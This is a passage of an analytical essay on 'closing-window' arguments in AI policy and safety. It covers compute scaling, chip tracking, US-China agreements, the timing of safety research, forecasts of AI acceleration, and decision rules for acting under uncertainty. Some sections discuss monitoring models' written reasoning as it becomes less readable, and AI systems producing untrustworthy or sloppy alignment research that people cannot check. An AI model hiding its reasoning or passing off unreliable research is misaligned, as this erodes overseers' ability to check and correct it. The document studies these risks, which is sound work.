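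They use a standard formula in which loss equals 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155, where C is the effective compute. No amount of compute can reduce the loss below 1.7. Because the exponent is small, each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30% of the loss above that level.

Both developers start with 10^20 operations and the same loss. With the paper's figures, the rich developer's advantage peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years the rich developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much, but its advantage has shrunk to about 0.09, and after twenty years it is about 0.01.

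Gundlach and colleagues call the years of large advantage a "governance window", when rules can target a few big organizations and those organizations can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. They add that small groups can also accumulate power during those years.

Their evidence is mixed. Models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (pieces of text) have rapidly narrowed the gap with the best models on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but the evidence on cheap training is inconclusive. They also doubt that their formula covers reinforcement learning, or contests that a slightly better competitor usually wins. Hacking is such a contest, so the smaller developer might stay far behind in the skill that matters most.

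Small developers can become dangerous without catching up with the leaders. At the paper's rates of improvement in chips and training methods, the cost of training a model to any fixed level of capability falls about 3.9-fold a year. A model that costs $100 million to train now would cost about $110,000 in five years. Whether that closes the window depends on how much defenses improve in the meantime, since a model that can break into today's computers may not be able to break into those of 2031.

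### Where the chips are

Most AI chips are still in places where governments could find them. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers that Barnett cites, Pilz and colleagues found that about 75% of the computing power was in the United States and 15% in China, though the survey covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total. Chip production is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns.

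The percentage of chips that inspectors find can mislead, because a hidden project needs a certain number of chips, not a certain share. If the world had 10 million AI chips and inspectors found 99% of them, 100,000 would still be missing. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Smuggling and ordinary sales both add to the number of chips outside the big data centers. The figures support Barnett's claim that tracking is feasible now and getting harder, but they don't show when it will become infeasible. A government has a better chance of tracking new chips, because it can watch the handful of factories that make them even if it can't find every old chip.

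### Models that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model. The weights of the largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Training a model may take tens of thousands of chips, but running it takes only a few. A treaty made after a dangerous model was released would therefore have to control far more computers than a treaty that prevented its training.

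Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem even if the developer had never released it, because developers save many copies during training and no known method would prove to a suspicious rival that all of them are gone. If a developer shares the weights with only a few partners, the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading, but they couldn't be sure they had succeeded.

This part of Barnett's argument depends more than any other on what counts as "catastrophically dangerous". The paper's definition includes models that could substantially help to develop harmful successors, or that someone could modify to do so. METR has already found that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. On a loose reading, the definition covers no existing models, but on a strict reading it may cover some. If it does, governments have missed the chance to rely on training limits alone and would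 also need to monitor how people use models.

If the best downloadable Chinese models stay three to six months behind the leading closed ones, governments would have only that long to act after the first dangerous model appears before anyone can download a comparable one. American rules can't prevent its release without China's cooperation.

### Agreeing before anyone has won

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the opportunity for an international agreement can end because one side is no longer willing to make it. Today, neither the United States nor China knows which of them would build superintelligence first. Each could promise that if it builds it first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one of them has done so, it has no reason to make that promise.

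A government that values each additional percent of the world's power and resources equally would be indifferent between a guaranteed 20% and a 20% chance of controlling everything, because both give an average of 20%. So the claim that a country would prefer the guaranteed 20% isn't true for every country.

A sure 20% share is better than a 20% chance of everything only if each extra percent is worth less than the one before. Suppose a government values a share at its square root. The sure 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × 1, or 0.20. That government would prefer even a sure 5% to the gamble. But if value is the square of the share, as it might be for a leader who cares mostly about dominance, the sure 20% is worth only 0.04 and the gamble is better.

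A government can also become unwilling to share before anyone wins, if it is confident enough that it will win. If the value of a share is its square root, an equal split is worth about 0.71 times as much as winning everything, so a government will refuse the split if it thinks its chance of winning is above 71%. If Washington and Beijing each believed they had a 75% chance, both would refuse, although at least one of them would have to be wrong.

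Even a government that doesn't mind taking risks might prefer to share the gains from AI if racing for them could destroy them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a smaller fraction of a much larger total can be worth more than a country could expect to gain by trying to win.

A promise to share also needs enforcement, and no court could make a country with superintelligence keep its word. But the loser might still have nuclear weapons, which would give the winner a reason to bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think advanced AI might help countries make commitments that others can trust. So this window may not close as completely as they suggest.

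It is still unclear whether the United States or China will win the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and argues that countries therefore gain little by giving up safety rules for a lead that won't last. The shrinking gap also means that neither side can be confident of winning, unless self-improving AI turns a small lead into a large one.

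### The red lines deadline

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organizations published the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations General Assembly. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on strongly enforced limits on what AI can do and how people can use it. Possible red lines included letting AI launch nuclear weapons and releasing systems that can copy themselves without human control.

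Governments have no such agreement, and less than four weeks of 2026 are left, so the campaign will almost certainly miss its target. Governments had about fifteen months to do something that took ten years for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Missing the target doesn't show that the chance has gone, because governments can sign the same agreement in 2027. The signers warned that the window for meaningful intervention would close, but they didn't say it would close on 31 December 2026. A later agreement may protect less if someone has already crossed one of the lines. For example, a ban on releasing self-copying systems would lose much of its value after the first release. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be just as useful a year late, provided nobody had already let AI launch them.

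### Washington and Beijing

The US government has so far favored competition over agreement. In February 2025, Vice President Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. That September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI. A year later, President Trump still answered calls to slow down by saying that America had to stay ahead.

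China says it wants international rules. In July 2025 it proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI, possibly based in Shanghai. But supporting an organization is much easier than letting American inspectors into Chinese data centers. A country that is slightly behind also has less to lose from rules that slow the leader.

Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today. If so, a strict treaty isn't possible now, and the first premise of the argument for hurrying is false for such a treaty. The premise may still be true for smaller steps, such as exchanging information about large data centers. The two governments matter more than any others, but Scher and colleagues estimate that if only they stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years.

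### Why willingness may grow

The philosopher Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks people judge the prospects for agreement too much by today's political climate. As evidence of danger grows and AI affects more people's lives, governments may become willing to do things that now seem absurd.

Carlsmith also argues that countries may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. In one example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country alone rushes to build superintelligence, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither does. Suppose a future led by your own country is worth 1, a shared one 0.7, one led by the rival 0.4, and extinction 0. If the rival goes slowly, going slowly too is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, while rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.50. If the rival rushes, going slowly is worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while rushing is worth 0.33 if each country is equally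 likely to get there first. Each country therefore does best by doing what the other does.

Now suppose leaders believe that all three risks are a tenth as large. If the rival goes slowly, rushing is worth 0.95 and going slowly 0.69. If the rival rushes, rushing is worth 0.66 and going slowly 0.38. Both countries will rush and get 0.66 each, although they would each get 0.69 if both went slowly. So leaders with the same values as before face a prisoner's dilemma if they believe the danger is small. Visible evidence of danger could change this by convincing them that the risks are large, which would make cooperation stable once each side expects it from the other, without any change in how much they trust each other.

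The history of nuclear arms control gives this some support. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and within ten months they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 1991, still deeply distrustful, they signed the first START treaty and let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites. That was 42 years after the first Soviet test, and by then they had built tens of thousands of warheads.

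Carlsmith doubts that restraint would last for decades even if governments agreed to it. Countries could cheat or stay out, new leaders could withdraw, and inspectors would struggle to verify limits on research. People might also become alarmed only after someone had released a model that nobody could take back.

If governments are becoming more willing to accept a strict agreement but less able to enforce one, an agreement is possible only if there is a time when they are both willing and able. They can make this more likely by acting now to preserve their ability to enforce a limit, before they agree on one. Barnett recommends tracking chips, building location devices into new ones, developing ways to monitor their use, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. None of these measures requires a treaty, and a government could stop most of them later.

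Renting out chips and tracking their location would have larger drawbacks than Barnett's phrase "relatively small costs" suggests. Renting makes universities and small companies dependent on a few cloud providers, and foreign customers may not want chips that report their location. Barnett also wants to keep chip production concentrated so that inspectors have fewer factories to watch, while MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread data centers and the chip supply chain across democratic countries so that no one can seize control of them. A government can pursue some of both goals by spreading these facilities only among countries that would accept inspections, but the agreement would then depend on more countries keeping their word.

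## Judging claims about safety research

Safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to detect when they don't. A typical closing-window claim is that some of this research must start now because it takes years and otherwise won't be finished before the systems that need it arrive.

The usual reply is that AI will soon do safety research far faster than people can. A few hundred researchers might spend years on a problem that AI could later work through in weeks, so their early effort would add little. If the reply is correct, the claim's third premise is false, because later AI can replace work done now.

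### Ord's argument about timing

Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote an essay in July 2014 on when to do different kinds of work to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). His main reason for delay was "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a threat is, the less people know about what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spent ten years making self-improving AI safer might find that AI wasn't the main danger, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to solve it anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Amodei's view that researchers couldn't have made good use of a pause in 2023 is a more recent version of this argument.

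Other work is worth more if people do it early. Ord's examples were working out which problems to tackle, training people, and raising money or recruiting so that more labor is available later. An hour spent recruiting early might produce a hundred hours of work in later decades.

Ord also gave a reason to start some research early, which he called serial depth. Some research has stages that must follow one another, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, so adding people at the end doesn't help much. Of the reasons Ord gave, this one is closest to the closing-window claim, and he was least sure of it. The business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

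In 2014, Ord recommended spending the next decade mainly on choosing problems, training and growth, and doing more of the specific research after that. There seemed to be plenty of time, since the median date that 174 surveyed experts gave for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. That decade ended in 2024, and many forecasts now put human-level AI much sooner. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes about 114 times as large in 26 years, but only 1.44 times as large in two. If dangerous systems are two years away, then by Ord's reasoning it is better to do the research now.

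After writing the essay, Ord added an argument from his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt for doing some specific research early as a hedge, even if the danger is probably far off. If the danger comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it, and the tenth researcher on a problem usually adds more than the thousandth.

At least one piece of early research proved useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published a way to train AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior, and five years later OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. It's harder to say how much the early start helped safety, because the method also made products better, so companies would have had a good reason to invent it themselves.

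### What people can leave to later AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of the reply. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, someone who searches for new drugs by hand today helps only the patients who need them before then. They also expect nanotechnology to arrive late, so they see little point in preparing for it now beyond making sure that a few people understand it.

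But people can leave a problem to later AI only if that AI arrives before the problem does and before the chance to solve it ends. Suppose a small group uses moderately capable AI to seize control of a government. Superintelligent AI might have been able to restore the balance of power, but by the time it exists, the group will control it. With the slow institutions and early precedents that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, the problem comes late but the chance to deal with it ends early.

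They also suggest early work that later AI wouldn't make redundant, because it lets people get help from AI sooner. Researchers can collect good data in a particular field or break a vague problem into well-defined questions, and governments can change the rules that stop officials from using the best models. When AI is improving very fast, getting its help a few months earlier could be very valuable.

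*Which questions can't we punt?* (2026) would postpone much more. It says a question about the later stages of AI should wait unless someone has a reason to think it is urgent, even if the subject is important and neglected. The paper is mostly about strategy research, the study of how AI will develop and what people should do about it, but it applies the same rule to the alignment of superintelligence (making it do what people intend).

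The period of mainly human research would end a month or two after the world's capacity for strategy research reached 100 times what it is today. The guess is that this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. At 100 times today's capacity, researchers could repeat five years of today's work in about 18 days, so anything they learn now is worth very little unless someone uses it before then.

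| Subject | Questions to postpone | Questions to study now |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | How governments could align or deploy superintelligence | How earlier systems might go wrong, and whether people can trust them with harder tasks |
| Law | How people and superintelligent agents could share a legal system | How to govern weaker AI |
| Coups | How to prevent coups that need very powerful AI | How to prevent nearer ones, and whether precedents set now affect later risks |
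| AI welfare | Exactly how companies should respond when an AI system reports on its own condition | Which decisions about AI systems will be hard to reverse, and when they will come up |
| Space | How to divide up the galaxies | At most, useful concepts and some early scoping |

Three kinds of work on distant problems are exceptions to the rule. The first is asking whether a problem might arrive early, in which case postponing it would be a mistake. The second is developing better concepts, because AI may learn to do research within an existing way of thinking before it can invent a new one. The third is building coalitions, which takes time. *Which questions can’t we punt?* also recommends a low-effort first attempt at most of the postponed questions, in case it was wrong to postpone them.

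The figure of 18 days may be too optimistic. It assumes that research speeds up in proportion to the labor available, which isn't true if researchers have to wait for experiments. It also assumes that whoever controls the AI will use it for safety research, but a company in a close race may prefer to use nearly all of it to build the next model.

Someone also has to check the work. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but no one can test a method for controlling superintelligence on a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. *Which questions can’t we punt?* lists this among the early problems and warns that AI could overwhelm researchers with "convincing-seeming slop". Checking is hardest for alignment research, because people would be asking AI systems they don't fully trust how to make such systems trustworthy.

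Many people in the field expect to rely on AI to solve alignment. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Patel (2026) writes in *Paul Christiano* that the hope is for AI systems to find the solution while AI is rapidly improving itself. That would be safe only if people had already learned to tell whether the first AI systems to take on this research were doing honest, competent work, so they can't leave that part of alignment to AI.

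The rule also depends on AI improving fairly smoothly. *Which questions can’t we punt?* concedes that work aimed directly at superintelligence could be reasonable for people with a different view. The obvious example is the view that AI will improve in a sudden jump. If AI went from modestly helpful to superintelligent in a few weeks, there might be no useful period for the postponed research.

### A lead-time example

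An example with invented numbers shows how much AI might change the last safe starting date. Suppose a safety project takes 24 months, with 12 spent thinking and 12 spent waiting for experiments. AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, so it takes 1.2 months. The experiments become only one and a half times as fast, because they still need time on scarce chips, so they take 8 months. The project now takes 9.2 months.

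The table counts back by each lead time from the first day of the year in which a dangerous system arrives.

| Help from AI | Lead time | Latest start if the system arrives in January 2028 | January 2030 | January 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | January 2026 | January 2028 | January 2038 |
| Thinking 10 times as fast | 13.2 months | November 2026 | November 2028 | November 2038 |
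| Thinking 10 times, experiments 1.5 times as fast | 9.2 months | March 2027 | March 2029 | March 2039 |
| Thinking 100 times, experiments 1.5 times as fast | 8.1 months | April 2027 | April 2029 | April 2039 |

Making the thinking 100 times as fast instead of 10 times saves only about another month, because the experiments already take up most of the time. A LessWrong discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa applies the same logic to programming. If half of a team's work isn't coding and AI doesn't speed that half up, even instant coding can at most double the team's output.

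The arrival date matters more than the speed-up, because the most extreme speed-up in the table saves less than 16 months, while the forecasts differ by 12 years. If the system arrives in January 2028, a project without AI help should have started almost a year ago.

The table's figures also hold only if researchers have the AI's help from the first day. If they get it only six months before the dangerous system arrives, they can do 65% of the project in that time (6/9.2). They have to do the other 35% beforehand at the old pace, which takes just over eight months, so they must start a little over 14 months before the system arrives. If they get the AI's help only when the dangerous system arrives, they need the full 24 months.

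AI can also bring the danger closer. Suppose the dangerous system would be 48 months away at the old pace of AI progress, but is only 24 months away because AI has doubled that pace. At the old pace, researchers could have waited 24 months before starting their project. Now they can wait only 14.8 months, even though the project takes less than half as long as before.

### How much AI is speeding up research

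The best public evidence on the speed-up comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment took eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

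The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

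METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't judge that finding well because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported METR's tests of public models and warned that the abilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure.

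If AI progress doubles in speed, individual researchers may be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that models improve through better methods and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.)

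Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If a standard economic formula gives the two equal weight, labor has to speed up by the square of the gain in methods, so a two- to threefold gain requires a four- to ninefold speedup. Researchers also make the easiest discoveries first, so sustaining the faster pace takes more and more help. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

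If that's right, the invented example isn't far-fetched. In that example, thinking also goes ten times as fast, but the whole project goes only 2.6 times as fast.

What staff report can be unreliable, though. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Newer tools seem to speed programmers up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), but METR can no longer measure the effect reliably with the same kind of trial.

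METR's estimate also may not apply to safety research, because it covers tasks with clear answers, where a model can practice and a computer can score the result. Much safety research can't be scored this way, so AI may speed up building dangerous systems more than making them safe. Researchers outside the AI companies are at a further disadvantage because they can't use the strongest models until the companies release them.

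### When the systems will arrive

Forecasters have moved their dates a long way in a short time. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that by February 2026 progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

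In the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, the group's forecast dates moved only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

Five days after METR's report, the forecasts changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their various methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

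METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI had sped up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. The chance of that happening by November had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. Such a surprising result may be too high, but they mostly concluded that their model was wrong.

That may well be correct, but it depends heavily on one uncertain number. If the true acceleration is 1.3 and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone accounts for a factor of only 1.24. That would fit the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. In November, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier because of the same report, so their agreement is weaker support than if each had found separate evidence.

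Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. The two agreed that this gap isn't huge and that even Erdil's estimate calls for a serious plan.

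The difference between these forecasts matters considerably for a research project. On Erdil's figures, a project that runs from December 2026 to December 2028 has about an 80% chance of finishing before AI surpasses every expert. On the figures of Lifland and colleagues, its chance of finishing too late is at least 35 to 65%, since that is the chance for 2027 alone. Somebody who relied on Erdil's median and waited until January 2038 would accept a 20% chance that it was already too late by 2029. So, on Cotton-Barratt's argument, the longer forecast is also a reason to start some projects now. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord now stresses that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date, and wants people to plan their whole portfolio of work with that in mind.

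In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will keep improving quickly and might automate AI research, but they argue that its effects on society will depend mostly on how fast people and organizations change. A hospital that buys a very capable model still has to retrain its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and rebuild its procedures. They also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones.

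Their argument implies that researchers have more time to study harms that arise as ordinary organizations adopt AI, such as lost jobs or bad medical decisions. It is less reassuring about dangers that begin inside an AI company, which can put a new model to work the day it finishes training. It also implies that safety research will take effect more slowly, because a finding protects nobody until companies change how they build or run their models. If that takes six months, every starting date in the table moves six months earlier.

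### The case of readable reasoning

Many frontier models write out steps in ordinary language before they answer. Reading these steps is one way to check what a model is trying to do. In July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups called this a "new and fragile opportunity" in the subtitle of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They warned that the opportunity might not last and urged developers to study it and consider how their decisions would affect it.

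This closing-window claim had no date, but it did specify the action and who should take it. It also tied the closing to choices that developers would make about future models, so outsiders could look for signs of it.

The signs came 14 months later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that monitoring the thoughts of AI models would keep getting harder, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*. OpenAI said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that the company hadn't intended this. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx called the lack of insight into models' reasoning "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". Pachocki's statement is good evidence, since an executive has little to gain by telling reporters that a new product line will be harder to supervise.

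So the warning was right about the direction, but the window hasn't closed. People can still read much of what models write, and a developer could decide to make the next model's reasoning easier to follow. That might make the model perform somewhat worse, and the drawbacks may grow as companies build more of their work around models that write less. On present evidence, the window is getting harder to keep open, but it isn't closing permanently.

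Researchers who wanted to use the opportunity had to move quickly. METR published early experiments on monitoring in January 2026, six months after the warning. A 24-month project that began on the day of the warning would have had ten months left when Astra came out.

Leaving this problem to later AI would be especially risky. If AI systems do most safety research, people will need ways to check it, and readable reasoning is one of the few they have. Researchers can still study old models after companies have moved to new ones, but the results will help with the new models only if those also reason in a form people can read.

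## Deciding when the evidence does not settle it

People often have to judge a closing-window claim without knowing whether the danger is real or how long the chance to prevent it will last. A government can pay now for a precaution it may not need, or wait a year to learn more and perhaps act too late. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, mostly in decisions about wild land and pollution.

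### What waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. The economist Claude Henry published much the same argument that year.

Suppose a town can drain a marsh to build a car park worth 60. The marsh will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances, so its average value is 50 and the car park looks better. But if the town waits a year, it will learn the marsh's value. Half the time it will then keep a marsh worth 100, and half the time it will build a car park worth 60. Waiting is therefore worth 80 on average, so its option value is 80 − 60 = 20.

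Option value is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, minus the average result of the choice that looks best beforehand. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the formula and proves that option value can't be negative, because someone who learns more can always stick to the original plan. But it is zero if nobody learns anything during the wait, or if nothing they could learn would change the decision. A legislator who wants to wait a year before regulating AI should therefore be able to say what somebody will learn in that year.

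Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to firms. Suppose a factory costs 100 and will bring in either 180 or 40, with equal chances, and the owner will learn which in a year. Building now earns an average profit of 10. Waiting, and building only if the factory will bring in 180, earns 80 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 40 (ignoring interest).

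*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) shows that the two theories measure different things, contrary to what Fisher argued. If the car park would have earned an extra 5 in its first year, Arrow and Fisher's measure is still 20, the value of what the town learns by waiting. Dixit and Pindyck's measure subtracts the lost 5, which leaves 15. A government needs Dixit and Pindyck's measure because it has to know whether the information is worth the delay.

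### Why irreversibility can favor either side

In both examples, waiting avoids the irreversible step. With a dangerous technology, both acting and waiting can do something that nobody can undo.

Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes the conflict for pollution. If a government makes power stations install filters and the pollution proves harmless, nobody can get the money back, which is a reason to wait. But there is also a reason to act if the pollution stays in the air for centuries, because nobody can remove it if it proves deadly. When damage is irreversible, the possibility of bad news matters most, since a government can later relax a rule that turns out to be too strict. The possibility of good news matters most when the costs of a policy are irreversible, because the government will regret requiring the filters if the pollution proves harmless.

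In AI policy, both acting and waiting can be hard to undo. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, and a law that barely passes may last for decades. The economist Sims counts political inflexibility among the costs of acting, and notes that these costs often outweigh irreversible environmental damage in calculations that compare the two.

The case for waiting can be strong. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, models a pollutant that builds up slowly while estimates of its harm keep changing. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a government should act once the expected benefits exceed the costs, but in this model it should wait until the benefits are γ/(γ − 1) times the costs. If the harm has no trend, γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2i/σ²), where i is the interest rate and σ is how much the estimate typically moves in a year. With i at 4% and σ at 20%, γ is 2, so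 the government should wait until the expected benefits are twice the costs.

That result applies to gradual harm. According to Pindyck's later review, models that include a catastrophe can favor early, strict action, but only if the pollution itself makes the catastrophe much more likely. If the catastrophe is equally likely whatever the government does, caution achieves nothing. Similarly, a country that slows its own AI companies gains little safety if foreign companies will reach the same dangerous point at the same time.

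Pindyck knows of no rule of thumb for weighing the two irreversibilities. But he points out that a policy is "rarely a now or never proposition", because governments can usually start with something limited.

### A rule for one year's delay

A simplified case shows how to calculate when waiting becomes too risky. Suppose a danger is real with probability r. Acting costs C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents harm H if it is. In a year everyone will know whether the danger is real, but the window will close before then with probability p.

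Acting now costs C for certain. Waiting costs nothing if the danger isn't real. If it is real, the government will either still have time to act, at a cost of C, or be too late and suffer H. The average cost of waiting is therefore r[(1 − p)C + pH]. Acting now is better when

C < r[(1 − p)C + pH], which rearranges to

p > C(1 − r) / [r(H − C)].

The fraction is the average amount wasted on a false alarm, divided by the average loss to the government if the window were certain to close before the government learned the truth.

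Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real and would do 100 units of harm if it is. If acting costs 1 unit, the government should act now when the window has more than about a 9% chance of closing within the year. If acting costs 5 units, the threshold rises to about 47%. At 10 units it reaches 100%, because the precaution then costs as much as the expected harm it prevents (10% of 100), so acting has no net benefit even if the window is certain to close.

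To use the rule, a decision-maker only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold. The threshold depends heavily on r, the chance that the danger is real. If r is 2% instead of 10%, the threshold for the cheap action rises from 9% to about 49%. Two people who agree on how fast the window is closing can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to hurry.

A government that fears losing a technological lead can use the same rule, as long as it includes in C the extra chance of an accident if its companies rush.

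The rule leaves out three things that can change the answer. A real danger may do harm during the wait, even if the window stays open. A year of study may not settle the question. And a government that regulates in ignorance may write a bad law that is hard to repeal. The table shows how much each matters when r is 10% and H is 100.

| Assumption | Threshold if acting costs 1 | Threshold if acting costs 5 |
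|---|---|---|
| The basic rule | 9% | 47% |
| A real danger does 5 units of harm during the wait | 4% | 44% |
| The year has only a 50% chance of revealing the truth, and the government acts anyway if it doesn't | 5% | 31% |
| Acting early has a 20% chance of producing a bad rule that sticks and costs 10 more | 29% | 68% |

The first two corrections favor acting sooner. If waiting a year would reveal nothing, the threshold falls to zero for any action worth taking. The last correction favors waiting, especially for the less burdensome action, whose threshold more than triples. An expiry date or an easy way to amend the rule would remove much of that increase.

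### Thresholds that nobody can see

Barnett concludes that governments should act early because they won't recognize when they lose the ability to restrain AI. Nobody knows what a model will be able to do until it has been trained, and nobody knows how to measure whether it could start dangerous AI development by itself, so clear signals may come too late.

Not knowing the date doesn't by itself justify acting now. Suppose the point of no return is equally likely to fall in any of the next ten years. The chance that it falls in the coming year is then 10%, which is just enough to justify the action that costs 1 but far too low to justify the one that costs 5. If the range is twenty years, the chance is 5%, which justifies neither. The point may also have already passed, in which case the money would be wasted.

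Barnett's argument is stronger when it is about learning. If the threshold is invisible, governments may learn very little from another year of watching, and waiting loses most of its value. Research on pollution gives this some support. Pindyck describes a model by the economists Tsur and Zemel in which pollution sets off a disaster once it reaches an unknown level, and the best policy is strongly cautious. But the government in that model can stop pollution from rising. The main chipmaking countries have considerable control over where new chips go, but much less over improvements in training methods, which researchers all over the world discover and publish.

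One objection is that the argument for acting early would justify acting on every closing-window claim at once. Nobody can tell at what point China's position in AI becomes unbeatable or regulation drives an industry abroad for good. Someone who always acts early when the threshold is unknown would have to slow AI down and speed it up at the same time.

Barnett could reply that the paper proposes only measures that are cheap and keep choices open. It calls them "initial infrastructure" for a possible restraint, not a halt. A crash program to win the race would be expensive and hard to reverse, so the same reasoning wouldn't support it.

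This reply works for part of Barnett's list. Requiring companies to report what their models can do and protecting employees who report dangers would cost little compared with the AI industry's spending, and a legislature could repeal both rules. But restricting who may buy chipmaking machines costs the sellers a great deal and gives the excluded countries a reason to build their own, which would end the concentration that Barnett wants to preserve.

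Even an inexpensive preparation has value only if a government later uses it. Suppose chip tracking cuts the chance of losing the option to restrain AI from 40% to 20%, the danger has a 10% chance of being real, and governments would have a 30% chance of agreeing to act on it. If the restraint would prevent 100 units of harm at a cost of 5, the tracking is worth 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 95, or 0.57 units, so it is justified only if it costs less than that. To justify a measure that keeps options open, its supporters therefore have to estimate what it costs and whether anyone would use them.

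### What false alarms cost

The rule counts only the wasted C as the harm from a false alarm, but a false alarm may also lead people to ignore the next warning. Researchers have studied this effect most directly with tornadoes, because about three quarters of US National Weather Service tornado warnings are false.

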